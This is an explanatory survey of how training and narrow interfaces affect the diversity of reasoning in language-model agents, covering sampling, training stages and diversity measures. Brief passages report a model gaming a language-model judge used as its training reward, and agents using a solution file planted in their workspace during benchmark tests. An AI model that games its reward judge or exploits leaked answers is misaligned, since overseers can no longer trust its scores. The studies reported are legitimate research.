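# Diversity of reasoning in language-model agents trained or run on narrow tasks and interfaces

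## How agents are trained and run, and where narrowness enters

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop: it reads the situation, reasons in text, acts through software and reads the result. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way, as do programs that search the web or handle refunds. An agent may reason differently, and sometimes act differently, each time it runs on the same task. Developers affect how much these runs differ, often without meaning to, when they choose training examples, a reward, a practice environment or a set of tools. Researchers have asked whether narrowing any of these also narrows the range of ways an agent reasons. The question is hard to settle because most studies measure something else, such as how many different answers or actions an agent produces, or how many tasks it solves.

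### How a model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses everything already in its context to compute a score for each token in a fixed vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The decoder, a separate piece of code, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the context, and the cycle repeats. The model's policy is the probability distribution over outputs that it defines for each input.

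A setting called temperature, T, changes the shape of the distribution before the draw. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent chooses among four actions, each treated as a single token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Action | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
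|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At temperature 1, the decoder samples from the distribution the model learned. Higher temperatures flatten that distribution, and *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) notes that it approaches a uniform distribution as the temperature goes to infinity. At temperature 0, most software always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

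Raising the temperature is a crude way to add variety. It never changes the ranking of the tokens, and it makes bad options more likely along with good ones. In the table, the chance of denying the request outright rises from about 2% to 8%. A higher temperature also doesn't easily undo the effects of training. The odds between two tokens are exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), so if training opens a gap of 10 points between their scores, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 1 and still about 148 to 1 at temperature 2. A line of reasoning that starts with the less likely token will hardly ever appear at either setting.

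### One task, followed through the loop

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that tool calling is what turns a model into an agent. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the necessary details in a fixed layout. A program then carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The program that runs this loop is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four components: the loop itself, a tool interface, a way to manage what enters and leaves the context, and controls such as limits and verification. The tool interface matters most for this report because it determines what the agent can observe and do in its environment, which may be an order database, a code repository or a game board.

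Suppose a customer disputes a refund on order A173. The harness assembles the first context, which is the agent's first observation, from its standing instructions, the refund policy, a list of tools and the customer's message. The model then writes a reasoning trace, perhaps that the refund depends on the delivery date and that nobody should promise money before checking it. Next it writes an action, a short structured line that names the order-lookup tool and the order number. The harness parses the line, queries the database and appends the returned record to the context. With this feedback, the model reasons that the parcel came late and that the policy covers late parcels, and it calls the tool that issues a credit. The harness reports success, the model writes a reply to the customer, and the loop ends.

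A rollout is the complete attempt, from first message to last. During training, a check then gives the attempt a score, called the reward, based for example on whether the database now contains the right credit.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treats each thought in the reasoning trace as a special kind of action. An ordinary action changes or queries the environment and returns an observation. A thought is only added to the context, where it affects what the model writes next. The space of possible thoughts is also much larger, because a thought can be anything expressible in language, while ordinary actions are limited to those the interface allows.

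Variety in reasoning traces therefore need not match variety in actions. Three different traces may end in the same order lookup. Two runs may also share every token up to the tool name, where one samples the lookup and the other samples an escalation to a human. The two agents then receive different observations, and their trajectories may never converge again. For this reason, Hydari and Iqbal advise managers to separate differences in wording from differences in action. They also point out that some variation doesn't come from sampling. A database may change between runs, a web page may go down, or a server may batch a request with other users' requests, which slightly changes the arithmetic. An experimenter who wants to attribute variety to the policy has to keep these conditions constant.

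### What each stage of training does to the policy

Training usually runs in four stages, and each leaves its mark on the distribution that the decoder later samples from.

*Pretraining* moves the policy from random output toward the patterns of a huge body of text, by adjusting the model to predict the next token. The result is a base model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard illustration of its habits: after the prompt "What is the capital of France?" a base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its data. (In experiments, "base" often means only the model that the experimenters started from, which may have had plenty of later training.)

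*Supervised fine-tuning* shifts probability onto the particular tokens in example outputs. The examples may come from people or from another model, called the teacher. Training on a teacher's outputs is a form of distillation. For an agent, an example is often a whole rollout, including reasoning and tool calls.

*Preference optimization* shifts probability from responses that people or other models judged worse to responses they judged better. Some methods first train a reward model on these judgments, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Others, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the language model on the judgments directly.

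*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, making those that pass an automatic check more likely and those that fail less likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each with the group. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average. If two of six attempts pass, the average is 1/3, so each success gets a weight of +2/3 and each failure −1/3.

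Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarizes the last three stages as form, taste and judgment. The order is a convention, and developers depart from it. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, the main models follow it closely, but one branch goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. In a newer recipe, which Lambert traces through several 2026 models, developers train a separate specialist for each domain and then distill all of them into one student. Kimi K3 was distilled from nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten each.

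### Four kinds of narrowness

**Few teachers or demonstrations.** Supervised fine-tuning teaches a policy both the methods in its examples and how often each appears. If the examples solve a type of problem in three ways, equally often, the training loss is lowest when the policy gives each way a third of the probability, and if they show only one way, when it gives that way all of it. Adding more examples does not fix this if they come from few sources. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reasoning branch of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces, all written by two teacher models.

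A coding agent's only reward might be 1 if its patch passes the unit tests and 0 otherwise. A policy that produces five different passing patches in five attempts then earns the same as one that produces the same passing patch five times. This reward neither favors nor penalizes variety, so whether reinforcement learning concentrates on one solution depends on the starting policy and the algorithm.

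**A small closed environment.** In a closed environment, the rules determine every possible situation. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) has models play games such as tic-tac-toe on a three-by-three board. There are nine opening moves, or three if rotations and reflections are ignored. An agent that trains only on such a game meets the same few decisions repeatedly.

Narrowness can enter through a restricted interface or answer format. The *ReAct* agents that answered questions from Wikipedia had three commands, which let them search for an entry and see its first five sentences, look up a string within the page, and finish with an answer. Wikipedia is enormous, so the environment was wide even though the interface was narrow. An answer format is the same kind of restriction. The tic-tac-toe prompt allows any step-by-step reasoning, then requires exactly one move in a fixed block of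 JSON (a standard notation for structured data).

Real projects often combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell which one is narrowing the agent's reasoning. The tic-tac-toe player, for example, has both a closed environment and a fixed answer format. One could widen only the format by letting it write its moves as free-form Python, or only the environment by keeping the JSON block and switching to a much larger game.

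### Training under a restriction, and merely running under one

A restriction on an agent's output can be applied while the model runs or trained into its weights. Suppose a developer needs every tool call to be valid JSON. Lambert describes two ways to do this. In constrained decoding, the serving software blocks, at each step, any token that would break the required format. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the original policy returns as soon as the developer turns the constraint off. The developer can instead train the model further until it reliably produces valid JSON unaided. This changes the weights, and dropping the JSON requirement later does not restore them. The training may also have built in other features the examples shared, such as a brisk style of reasoning before each call.

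Lee and colleagues write a rollout as a sample from π(· | x, h), where π is the policy, x the task and h the harness. Running an agent under a restriction changes h but not π. The restriction can still affect the reasoning, because every later token depends on the format instructions in the context, but the effect should disappear when those instructions are removed. Training under a restriction changes π itself. The distinction is somewhat less clear in reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from rollouts it produces through the narrow harness.

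An experimenter can isolate the effect of how an agent is run by keeping the weights fixed and changing the interface. The experimenter can isolate the effect of training by training copies of a model under different restrictions and then running them all under the same conditions. A study that trains and tests agents in a single narrow setting cannot isolate either effect. The experimenter in such a study may also mistake trouble using the interface for a lack of knowledge, since a coding agent may identify the right fix and still mishandle the shell, as Lee and colleagues observe.

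### Why attempts should differ, and when they need not

The plainest reason to care about diversity of reasoning is that it can help when an agent gets repeated attempts at a task. Two agents might each solve 20% of a set of tasks on the first try, one because it has a 20% chance on every task and the other because it always solves the same fifth of them and never the rest. With ten independent tries per task and a reliable way to recognize a success, the first agent would solve 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of the tasks, while the second would still solve 20%. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is usually called pass@k. The two agents differ on this measure for ten attempts, though they would get the same score on single attempts.

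Search also needs diverse reasoning. A program that extends several partial solutions and keeps the promising ones wastes computation if all the branches contain the same idea.

Further reinforcement learning also depends on differences between attempts. When all the attempts in a GRPO group get the same reward, each reward equals the group average, so every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With six attempts, this happens about 3% of the time at a success rate of 50%, and about 74% of the time at 95% or 5%. Lee and colleagues therefore restrict this stage to tasks on which the starting model succeeds sometimes but not always. The algorithm depends on differences in reward rather than in reasoning, so six distinct correct solutions give zero weights, just as six copies of one solution would.

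A loss of variety can be an improvement, however, because errors are a form of variety. A model that answers a sum correctly sixteen times out of sixteen is less varied than one that guesses, but it is the better model. Customers with identical refund claims also have reason to want identical treatment. Training that makes a model more accurate on such tasks tends to remove some variety by removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore separate the loss of variety that comes from eliminating incorrect outputs from the loss that remains among correct ones. This separation requires tasks with checkable answers, which excludes much of what agents do, such as writing and giving advice.

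## What counts as diverse reasoning, and how it is measured

Two attempts at a problem can differ in strategy even when they reach the same answer. In one problem from a school mathematics competition, a child has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving one cube out. There are 1,260 different towers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the solutions that people have posted online into two strategies. One is to put the leftover cube on top of the tower. Each eight-cube tower then matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and there are 9!/(2! · 3! · 4!) = 1,260 of these. The other is casework on the colour of the leftover cube, which gives 280 towers for red, 420 for blue and 560 for green, or 1,260 in total.

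An agent's attempts at this problem can differ in at least five ways.

| What varies | Two attempts that differ in it |
|---|---|
| Wording | One calls the last cube "forced", the other calls it "the only one left" |
| Meaning | Both use casework, but one also checks the method on a smaller tower |
| Strategy | One arranges all nine cubes, the other uses casework |
| Actions | One works out the factorials in its text, the other calls a Python tool |
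| Final answer | One answers 1,260, the other starts from 8! instead of 9! and answers 140 |

Different measures of diversity can change independently, and even in opposite directions. Correct attempts at the tower problem all share one final answer, even when their strategies differ. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from Olmo 3's base model with stories from its reasoning branch. A score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning branch, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They deleted the reasoning traces before measuring, so these figures describe only the finished stories.

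Strategy is the hardest of the five to define, because someone has to decide where one strategy ends and another begins. GPT-5.4 solved the tower problem by taking all 3⁸ = 6,561 colorings of eight cubes and subtracting those with too many of some color. This counts as casework under Yang and colleagues' scheme, though another mathematician might call it a third strategy. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint. Annotators who applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions agreed on 80% of them. They agreed on 91% of pairs in intermediate algebra but only 67% in counting and probability, the area the tower problem belongs to.

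### Errors also count as variety

Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at the tower problem before training. Eight are correct, four by each strategy, and the other eight give eight different wrong answers. After training, all sixteen are correct, eight by each strategy. The number of distinct answers has fallen from nine to one, but only because the model stopped making mistakes. If all sixteen correct attempts had used the nine-cube strategy, the number would also have fallen to one, but casework would have disappeared.

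A measure of variety among correct outputs alone, such as the one Karouzos and colleagues report, can separate these two cases, but it can be hard to compare between models. A stronger model produces correct outputs on harder problems, so the averages for two models may cover different sets of problems, with different numbers of outputs for each. To address this in their comparison of training methods, Lee, Kim and colleagues keep only problems on which every checkpoint of their smaller model, including the starting one, gave at least 16 correct solutions. Their results therefore describe only problems the starting model could already solve fairly often.

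### Entropy and collision probability

If a model produces outcome i with probability pᵢ, the entropy of its outcomes is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. An even choice between the two tower strategies has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy H gives the effective number of outcomes, which is the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same entropy. The even split has 2 effective strategies, and the 90–10 split has about 1.4.

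Collision probability is the chance that two independent draws give the same outcome:

C = Σᵢ pᵢ².

The inverse of the collision probability, 1/C, is also an effective number, but it gives rare outcomes less weight than entropy does. If a model used one strategy 91% of the time and nine others 1% of the time each, the effective number would be about 1.6 by entropy and 1.2 by collision probability. A researcher who looked only at the second figure could easily overlook the nine rare strategies, which would appear over many repeated attempts.

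Both measures depend on what the experimenter treats as an outcome. If the outcomes are whole traces, an even choice between the words "cube" and "block" adds one bit, as much as an even choice between two strategies. Long traces are also so rarely identical that C is close to zero even for a model that always uses the same strategy. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore also use a softer version of C, the expected similarity of two independent outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. They divide the model's collision probability by that of a target, such as a set of human answers, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the target. On a collection of programming problems, four models had median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning, so some were more varied than the human programmers by this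 measure. If nearly all people solve a problem the same way, a model that also solves it that way will have a high collision probability, but this is not a fault.

Length also causes confusion. Training software usually logs the average entropy of the next token, not the entropy of a complete output. If a model writes 100 tokens at 0.5 bits each, the output's total entropy is 50 bits. If training leads it to write 400 tokens at 0.25 bits each, the entropy per token halves but the total doubles to 100 bits. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, split the total into uncertainty about the output's length and about its content at a given length. They also warn that length distorts other measures. For example, longer texts reuse more of their vocabulary, which lowers scores based on distinct phrases even if the ideas don't repeat.

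### Embedding distance and the Vendi score

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between texts a and b, with vectors e(a) and e(b), is

d(a, b) = 1 − e(a) · e(b) / (‖e(a)‖ ‖e(b)‖).

Mean pairwise distance averages this over all pairs in a set of n outputs:

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over i < j.

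This average grows more slowly as variety increases. For large samples divided evenly among completely dissimilar groups, it is about 0.5 with two groups, 0.75 with four and 0.88 with eight. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that doubles each time the number of such groups doubles. It starts from a table K of similarities between every pair of outputs, in which each output has a similarity of 1 to itself. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the Vendi score is

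VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the probabilities in the entropy formula. The score ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when they are completely dissimilar, so it gives an effective number of distinct outputs. Four traces on the tower problem, two using each strategy, score 2 if traces with the same strategy have similarity 1 and traces with different strategies have similarity 0.

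Real embeddings rarely separate strategies so cleanly. Every trace on the tower problem mentions cubes, colors and factorials, so two different strategies might have a similarity of 0.9. The same four traces would then score about 1.2. Four paraphrases of the nine-cube strategy, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the others, would score 1.8, so the set with one strategy would look more diverse than the set with two.

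Lee, Kim and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in real solutions. They attribute it partly to text that solutions share regardless of approach, such as restated conditions and answer formatting. In the problems they annotated, the median word overlap among correct solutions was 61%. Paraphrasing also distorted the results. After local rewrites, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, the measures scored pairs with the same approach as farther apart than pairs with different approaches. The measures could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but they did much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. A measure that first uses a language model to break each solution into steps showed the same weakness.

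Choosing a better formula helps only to a limited extent. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures on datasets that separately varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them and how different the categories were. No measure responded to only one of these properties. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in earlier work, did worse than several others, and its correlation with the true ordering roughly halved when they moved from simulated vectors to Wikipedia sentences. They recommend against using it. Graph entropy, computed from a network built over the embeddings, did best overall, followed by the Vendi score. But results for some measures changed with the embedding model, and the texts were single sentences, so the ranking may not hold for reasoning traces thousands of tokens long.

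### Sorting solutions by strategy

The alternative is to classify strategies directly. Lee, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach and told it to merge doubtful cases. It matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, and disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators were unanimous. Their measure, cov@N, is the expected number of groups among N correct solutions, and it depends heavily on N. A model that uses the nine-cube strategy 90% of the time and casework the other 10% would average 1.2 strategies in two correct solutions and 1.8 in sixteen.

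A language-model judge can also become unreliable once its verdicts are used as a training reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues rewarded a model for producing approaches that one judge considered distinct. Over training, the number of distinct approaches counted by that judge fell by 18%, while the number counted by a judge not used in training fell by 38%. The model had apparently learned to produce differences that only the first judge recognized.

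Yang and colleagues compared models with people by counting the solution strategies each produced. Two language models assigned each model-written solution to a strategy, and human coders settled disagreements. On 80 competition problems, four leading models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, answered 95% to 100% correctly when asked for one solution. When asked for multiple distinct strategies, each model produced between 110 and 184 valid ones in total, compared with 217 in the human reference set. This comparison favors people because the reference set pools the work of a whole online community, while each model answered once. Together, the four models found 175 of the human strategies and 50 others, for a total of 225. Because the prompt asked for variety, these totals measure what the models can list on request, and their ordinary attempts may be much more alike.

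### Pass@k, an indirect measure

Many studies avoid classifying strategies and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, its average over T problems is

pass@k = (1/T) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

An experimenter draws n attempts on each problem, counts the c correct ones and computes 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

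Suppose that on each attempt, model A solves half the problems with probability 0.5 and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem with probability 0.1. On one attempt, A scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B scores 0.10. With 32 attempts, A has almost certainly solved everything it can and scores about 0.50, while B scores 1 − 0.9³², or about 0.97. B overtakes A at the seventh attempt. Such crossings are central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning shrinks the range of problems a model can solve.

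Pass@k depends only on the success rates and doesn't measure how many different correct solutions produced them, a limitation that *LUMOS* (2026) also points out. The example therefore doesn't show that B reasons more diversely than A. B might use the nine-cube strategy every time and get the arithmetic wrong in nine attempts out of ten, while A might switch freely between strategies on the problems it can solve.

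Guessing also inflates pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on probability problems that had only 30 possible answers between them. With 8,192 attempts per problem, even the starting model reached a pass@k of 1. Random guessing among those 30 answers would reach about 0.97 with 100 attempts. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32.

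Dragoi and colleagues suggest reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Raising τ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces model B's coverage from every problem to none, while model A's stays at half. They prove that pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 32, about 97% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.1, so pass@k mostly reflects whether a model ever succeeds. Cover@τ adds information about reliability but, like pass@k, does not measure which strategies a model uses.

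### Variety within a task and between tasks

All the measures so far can describe repeated attempts at one task. An agent's reasoning should also differ from one task to the next, because the tasks differ. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate these two sources of variety with a standard identity from information theory. Let X be the input, such as a puzzle, and Z the reasoning trace. The joint uncertainty about both is the same whichever comes first:

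H(X) + H(Z | X) = H(Z) + H(X | Z).

Here H(Z | X) is the entropy that remains in the trace once the puzzle is known. Moving H(X | Z) to the left-hand side gives

H(Z) = [H(X) − H(X | Z)] + H(Z | X).

The bracket is the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about which puzzle produced it. This is the mutual information, I(X;Z), so

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z | X).

Four equally likely puzzles show how the terms trade off. All values are in bits.

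| Traces the agent uses | Total, H(Z) | Within a puzzle | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same four boilerplate traces, equally often, on every puzzle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One tailored trace for each puzzle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two tailored traces for each puzzle, equally often | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One boilerplate trace for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, each trace has probability 1/4 on any given puzzle, so H(Z | X) = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. The trace gives no information about the puzzle, so the mutual information is 0. In the row below, the puzzle determines the trace, so the entropy within each puzzle is 0. The trace also identifies the puzzle, so the mutual information is 2 bits. The total is 2 bits in both cases. A developer who monitored only the entropy within each puzzle would prefer the boilerplate agent. Wang and colleagues use the term "template collapse" for a drift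 toward that agent's behavior during training.

Real traces are too long and varied to tabulate their probabilities. Wang and colleagues instead compute how likely the model would be to write each trace under every input in a batch, then check whether the true input gives the highest likelihood. With 64 inputs, traces that carried no information about their source would pass this check about 1.6% of the time. Mutual information can establish that a trace depends on the input, but not that the reasoning method does. For example, a trace that begins by copying out "two red, three blue and four green cubes" is easy to match to its puzzle even if everything after that is boilerplate.

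### What a fall in entropy removes

Developers often watch entropy during reinforcement learning and treat a steep fall as a warning. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, argue that the size of the fall matters less than what the model has stopped producing, which could be errors, redundant wording or valuable strategies. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p, they split the entropy of complete traces exactly:

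H(Z) = h(p) + p · H(Z | success) + (1 − p) · H(Z | failure),

where h(p) is the entropy of the outcome itself, success or failure. Among successful traces with valid reasoning, they split it again. If S is the strategy, then H(Z) = H(S) + H(Z | S), which is variety of strategy plus variety of expression within each strategy.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Its successes are spread evenly over four strategies, each in four wordings, and its failures are spread evenly over sixteen wrong traces. The total entropy of its traces is 1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 5 bits. Entropy falls to 4 bits if training makes just one of these changes: eliminating the failures, reducing each correct strategy to a single wording, or eliminating three of the four correct strategies. Only the last change reduces the number of correct strategies, but it can't be distinguished from the others by total entropy.

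Yu and colleagues define solution-mode collapse more strictly than a fall in entropy. They consider only traces that reach the right answer by valid steps, since an automatic check of the answer would also accept a trace in which two mistakes cancel out. From these traces they compute the effective number of strategies, exp(H(S)), where H(S) is the entropy over strategies in natural units. Collapse occurs when training substantially reduces this number and suppresses some valid strategies that the starting model used with non-negligible probability, though these need not become impossible. They call a smaller reduction contraction, and reserve "harmful collapse" for contraction that comes with worse results over many attempts or on unfamiliar problems.

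They tested the argument by training two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, under six reinforcement-learning methods. Entropy did not predict which method would give the most accurate model. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet single-attempt accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger. GTPO also kept the smallest share of the starting models' effective strategies, 84% and 86%. Its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 92.8% to 85.6% for the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the larger.

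Across methods, models that retained more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, but the evidence comes from six trained models at the smaller size and five at the larger, each trained once, with a language model judging validity. Every trained model that Yu and colleagues could assess had lost some strategy diversity, with losses ranging from 0.1% to about 16%. They describe these losses as contraction and set no threshold for collapse.

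## Why a restricted interface need not restrict reasoning

It is natural to suppose that an agent with only a few things it can do will come to think in only a few ways. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A restriction leaves the agent with fewer actions that it can take, or that earn a reward.
2. The model concentrates its probability on those actions.
3. Its reasoning narrows along with its actions.
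4. The reasoning it loses includes valid reasoning, not only errors.
5. The loss persists when the agent later works without the restriction.

Someone who accepts all five steps should expect an agent trained on a handful of commands to reason in less varied ways in every setting. Each step is open to objection, but the move from actions to reasoning is the weakest because it does not follow from the steps before it.

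### Restrictions and actions

Removing a tool may rule out fewer actions than it seems to. A coding agent without a dedicated editing tool can still make nearly any edit through an ordinary command-line shell. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) compared agents with and without such a tool on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a file containing the complete solution planted in each agent's working directory. Agents with the editing tool fixed more bugs, but agents restricted to the shell used the planted file about twice as often. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool go straight to editing and look around less. This is only one behavior, but it became more common under the restricted interface, which is the opposite of what we would expect if restricting the interface restricted reasoning.

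A small set of actions also doesn't force a model to favor one of them. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, models trained on every optimal move in a position generally kept more varied play than models trained on just one of those moves. Both kinds of model had the same legal moves, so the difference came from the training examples.

### Many traces can end in one action

Suppose the actions do narrow. Let Z be the reasoning trace and A the action, for one fixed input. The identity that related inputs to traces also relates traces to actions:

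H(Z) + H(A | Z) = H(A) + H(Z | A).

If the trace settles the action, H(A | Z) is zero, and

H(Z) = H(A) + H(Z | A).

The variety of traces is therefore the variety of actions, H(A), plus the variety among traces that lead to the same action, H(Z | A). Limiting the actions caps H(A) but not H(Z | A).

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and it has eight equally likely lines of argument, four ending in "yes" and four in "no". Its traces have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of entropy, with 1 bit for the answer and 2 bits for the choice among the four arguments for that answer. If the interface accepts only "yes", the entropy of the answer falls to zero, but several things could happen to the traces.

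| Answers allowed | Arguments the agent uses | Entropy of answers | Entropy of traces, given the answer | Total entropy of traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | All eight | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Yes only | All eight | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Yes only | The four that favored "yes" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Yes only | One | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes or no | One for each answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that can only answer "yes" but keeps all eight arguments will sometimes argue for "no" and then answer "yes" anyway. This would happen if the software let the model finish its trace and then blocked every answer except "yes". The reasoning would be as varied as before, though half of it would no longer affect the outcome. The bottom row shows the reverse case, in which the agent loses most of its arguments but its answers stay as varied, so a researcher who measured only the answers would see no change.

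The reasoning trace largely determines the action in at least one setting. *State-OPD* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each turn of 64 runs, the experimenters collected two sets of sixteen responses. For the first set, they kept the agent's original reasoning and resampled only the action, and all sixteen actions were the same at 88.5% of turns. For the second, they resampled the reasoning too, and the figure fell to 44.3%. Different reasoning therefore often led to different actions, but it also often led to the same one. The experimenters counted distinct actions, not strategies, so some of the traces that led to the same action may have expressed one idea in different words.

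In other settings, the reasoning trace may have less influence on the action. As the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states, rewarding a model for its answers doesn't ensure that its reasoning affects them. If the trace had no influence on the action, the variety of actions would be no evidence of how varied the traces are, and the argument would fail at the same step.

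Reasoning may even narrow when an agent gains an action. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven commercial models competition mathematics problems that code can help with but not fully solve, and tested the models with and without being able to run Python. Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, but models that had it sometimes checked many cases by computer where a proof was needed. Correct solutions written with Python left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% without it. A language-model judge also preferred the reasoning without Python in about 52% of comparisons. These gaps are small, and for two of the seven models the judge preferred the solutions with Python. A solution may also omit reference steps because it uses another valid method, so this is weak evidence about diversity.

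### How a restriction could still narrow reasoning

The entropy identity shows that restricting an agent's actions does not automatically narrow its reasoning. A restriction could still narrow reasoning by acting as a cue, by giving the agent less varied observations, or by changing which reasoning traces earn reward in training.

Format instructions in the context can cue a different kind of reasoning. The software that enforces the format is a separate matter. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, work out when it affects the trace. Let q be the question, R the reasoning trace and F the format. If enforcement starts only after the model has finished reasoning, then

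P(R | q, F) = P(R | q),

and the distribution of traces stays as it was. If the model has to reason inside the format, for example in one field of a JSON object, then

P(R | q, F) = P(R | q)/c if R obeys the format, and 0 otherwise,

where c is the total probability of the traces that obey it. A sound argument with a misplaced quotation mark then has no chance of appearing. Late enforcement can also misfire. In one version of the method that Nguyen and colleagues tested, an opening brace switched enforcement on, so a model that wrote a brace while reasoning could cut itself short.

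Both formulas hold the prompt fixed, but requiring a format usually means adding instructions that describe it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes most of the accuracy that open models lose under a required format to these instructions rather than to enforcement of the format.

An agent's later reasoning builds on what it observes. An agent that can read only the first five sentences of an encyclopedia entry can't reason about the sixth. But showing an agent more doesn't guarantee that it will reason about more. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Engländer and colleagues added a command that returned the complete solution to the task. The open model gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation for this command in 97.5% of its runs and used the command in 0.5%. When agents saw a planted solution but didn't use it, their reasoning usually didn't mention it.

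Less informative observations during training can even help agents cope with changed conditions. Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, trained agents on sequences of related text games with a hidden pattern, such as a guessing game whose answers always come from the same few numbers. After each game, some agents learned only whether they had succeeded, while others also saw the correct answer. The experimenters tested each agent under all four combinations of these two kinds of feedback and two prompts. Agents trained on the sparser feedback coped better when conditions changed. The experimenters measured reward, so the result doesn't establish that these agents' reasoning was more varied.

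Training can narrow reasoning more directly, because it changes the probability of the trace as well as the action. If a developer fine-tunes the refund agent only on attempts that end in "yes", the four arguments for "no" drop out of the training data. Training can also narrow reasoning when the answers are unrestricted, if the demonstrations all use the same strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned to solve problems by reasoning forward, backward, or with a mixture of the two, and then went through reinforcement learning. On harder problems, accuracy leveled off at about 60% for the forward-only models and 50% for the backward-only ones. The models trained on both became nearly perfect, because reinforcement learning could select the strategy that suited each problem.

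### What disappears, and for how long

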